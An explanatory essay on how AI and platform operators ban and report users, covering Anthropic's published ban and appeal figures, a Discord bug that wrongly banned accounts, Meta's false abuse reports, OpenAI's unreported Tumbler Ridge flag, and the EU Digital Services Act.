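Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026 in the July update of its Transparency Hub. The figures for earlier half-years come from its February 2025 report and its August 2025 and January 2026 updates. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

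| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

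It is tempting to conclude that 10.6% of the latest bans were wrong, or only 0.4%. Neither percentage measures precision.

The 10.6% covers only people who chose to appeal, about one in 29 of those banned. Innocent users who depend on Claude for work have a strong reason to appeal, which would make the percentage too high. But other innocent users may give up or move to another chatbot, and guilty users may appeal because they have little to lose.

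Using the 0.4% as an error rate assumes that every ban nobody successfully appealed was correct. The published figures are compatible with error rates of both 1% and 10%. At 1%, there would be 114,000 wrongful bans, and 37% of those users would have got their accounts back. At 10%, there would be 1.14 million, and fewer than 4% would have got them back.

Appeal outcomes also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers can repeat the original mistake, as they can with flagged conversations, or restore a guilty user's account out of leniency. Some appeals decided in one half-year may concern bans from the previous one.

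Even the true share of wrongful bans wouldn't show how well Anthropic detects jailbreak attempts. The company bans people for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which regions it serves. Someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country may never have tried to jailbreak it. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. A less accurate detector could produce that pattern, but so could a more generous appeals team or a campaign against a different kind of violation. The two 2025 pages mention only usage policy violations, while both 2026 pages add the other terms and the regional rules. The broader wording makes comparisons with earlier periods less reliable, but it appeared before the jump to 11.4 million bans, so it can't explain the jump by itself.

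Anthropic could estimate the share of wrongful bans directly by having people recheck a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they checked 150 and found no mistakes, the upper limit on that share would be 2% by the rule of three. That is the highest acceptable share if a wrongful ban is 50 times as bad as a missed attempt. To judge its jailbreak detector, Anthropic would have to sample only bans for jailbreak attempts.

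### Discord's wrongful bans

An operator that plans a mild response can still impose a severe one by accident. In July 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned thousands of people over harmless images. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes the company's figures of about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 over one weekend. Users said the images included chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft.

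Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags similar ones. It intended to pause a user's uploads while an employee checked the flag. Because of a bug, the software instead banned the account and could not lift the ban automatically. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reports the same events and adds that the bug affected users whom Discord had already cleared.

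The sources disagree about whether anyone reviewed the images. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) claims that the glitch bypassed human review. Windows Central quotes Discord as saying that an employee always reviews flagged content before any action. Discord clearly banned users without waiting for a reviewer's decision.

The mistake affected only about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. A false-positive rate that low might be acceptable for a brief pause in uploads, but the company applied a far harsher penalty on the same evidence. Operators can guard against this by requiring a recorded human decision before the software can issue a ban. They can also set an alarm for a sudden rise in bans or successful appeals. Discord says it has restored every account, though Windows Central notes that X users dispute this in a correction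 they added.

Even when a flag is correct, the penalty should fit the violation. Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* describes an earlier review in which Discord's team criticised "three strikes" policies for imposing the same penalty on minor and major violations. Under the cost rule, someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing shouldn't face the same penalty as someone who seeks a nerve agent, because missing the second would risk far more harm.

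### Reports that burden investigators

A report to the authorities can do more harm to an innocent user than a ban, and takes up investigators' time. Meta's reports of suspected child abuse show both problems, although they don't concern jailbreak attempts.

CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a high school student whose account Meta disabled for alleged child sexual exploitation. Her mother said the girl rarely posted, and then only her artwork or her friends. Meta told her she couldn't request another review. Another young woman lost an account about her dogs on the same grounds, and Meta apologised and restored it only after the television station got involved. Journalists hear from people who complain, so these cases can't show how often Meta is wrong.

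CBS News also cites published reports of testimony in a New Mexico trial in which the state has accused Meta of failing to protect children. An abuse investigator reportedly testified that Meta's use of AI was inundating investigators with false reports and leaving them less time to find real abusers. This is a second-hand account of one witness, with no count of the false reports.

The volume makes the claim plausible. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, received 20.5 million in 2024, and more than half came from Meta. If only 1% of Meta's reports were wrong, investigators would have had to deal with over 100,000 false ones.

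The harm from a wrongful report therefore includes any delay to real cases. One extra false report may take an investigator a few minutes, but 100,000 could keep investigators from noticing a child who needs help. Meta doesn't bear most of that harm, so it has less reason than the investigators to reduce false reports.

Separating reports by the strength of their evidence may help. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the same centre 15,079 reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a machine-learning detector that looks for new ones. Investigators who know which method produced a report, and how often each method is wrong, can decide what to read first.

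### The Tumbler Ridge case

Failing to report someone can be far worse than a false alarm. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school, then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The published accounts describe conversations about gun violence, not a jailbreak attempt.

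O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then closed it for breaking the rules but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. After the shooting, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

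Several lawsuits give a different account of the review. They allege that an internal safety team recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the people making these decisions do prioritise safety and that an executive named in the suits was not involved in the original decision. British Columbia has also sued, and its complaint likewise alleges that reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These remain allegations. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police.

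OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary writes that the company would now refer the account, because it can now consider an attack imminent even if the user has not discussed its target, method and timing. According to OpenAI's April 2026 description of its procedure, trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. Staff investigate a small number of cases, using structured criteria, and can consult mental-health experts. The company says it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

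With looser criteria, a company will report more dangerous people and more harmless ones. According to the Vietnamese newspaper article *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026), lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting this case would have meant reporting thousands of others. If so, the company faced a base-rate problem. If, for example, only one of 5,000 similar accounts belonged to a future killer, reporting them all would have a precision of 0.02%.

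That doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported them, because missing a killer does so much harm. Suppose the police would have prevented the attack one time in ten. If a mass shooting is 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, the cost rule supports a referral at any probability above 0.01%, so reporting all 5,000 would be right. If it is only 10,000 times as bad, the required probability is about 0.1%, and reporting them all would be wrong. People could easily disagree tenfold about the relative harms, since a wrongful referral might end with a brief phone call or with armed officers at the door of someone in a mental-health crisis. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, and then it can't direct them to help.

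Some of the 5,000 accounts would also be more suspicious than others, which the example leaves out. If reviewers could pick out the 50 most worrying, and the future killer was among them, precision would rise to 2%. Good human judgement therefore matters more here than a small change in the automated threshold.

The case is also easier to judge now than it was in June 2025. The public hears about the account that belonged to a killer, but not about similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. A missed warning can have terrible consequences, but we can't tell from one tragedy how often such warnings are right.

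The second account shows a weakness of bans as well. After closing an account, the operator may no longer be able to see what the person is doing, even though the danger remains, and a new account starts with no history of flags. O'Leary promised that the company would get better at detecting people who return after a ban and would regularly review the thresholds its detectors use for violence.

### What EU law requires

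Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that transmit, store or publish other people's content to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If a company moderates content automatically, the report must include indicators of the system's accuracy and its possible rate of error. Most small firms are exempt from the reporting requirement.

The article doesn't specify which error rate it means. The detector in the running example misclassifies 1.0% of all conversations, but 91.7% of its flags are wrong. A company could publish only the 1.0% and leave readers with little idea of how often its flags are wrong.

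Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When a service removes content or suspends an account because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it generally has to give that user a clear and specific explanation. The explanation must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated systems and how to challenge the decision. This could help an innocent user correct a false alarm. It could also help an attacker avoid the next flag, but the Act requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances.

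Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after such a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone. Most small firms are exempt from this duty too. The article doesn't require a person to approve the original suspension.

These duties don't automatically apply to every chatbot. The Act defines an online platform as a hosting service that spreads users' information to the public at their request. A chatbot doesn't spread a private conversation to the public, so Article 20 probably doesn't cover a ban for a jailbreak attempt made there. It is less clear whether storing a user's chat history makes the service a host under Article 17.

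Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) takes the position that only some aspects of its chatbot service, Claude.ai, fall within the Act. The overview doesn't list them, but it describes working with a search provider to block illegal web addresses, which suggests that web search is one. If Anthropic bans a user in Paris for a jailbreak attempt, the feature they used may therefore determine whether they have a right under the Act to an explanation and a human decision on a complaint, or only access to the company's own appeals process.
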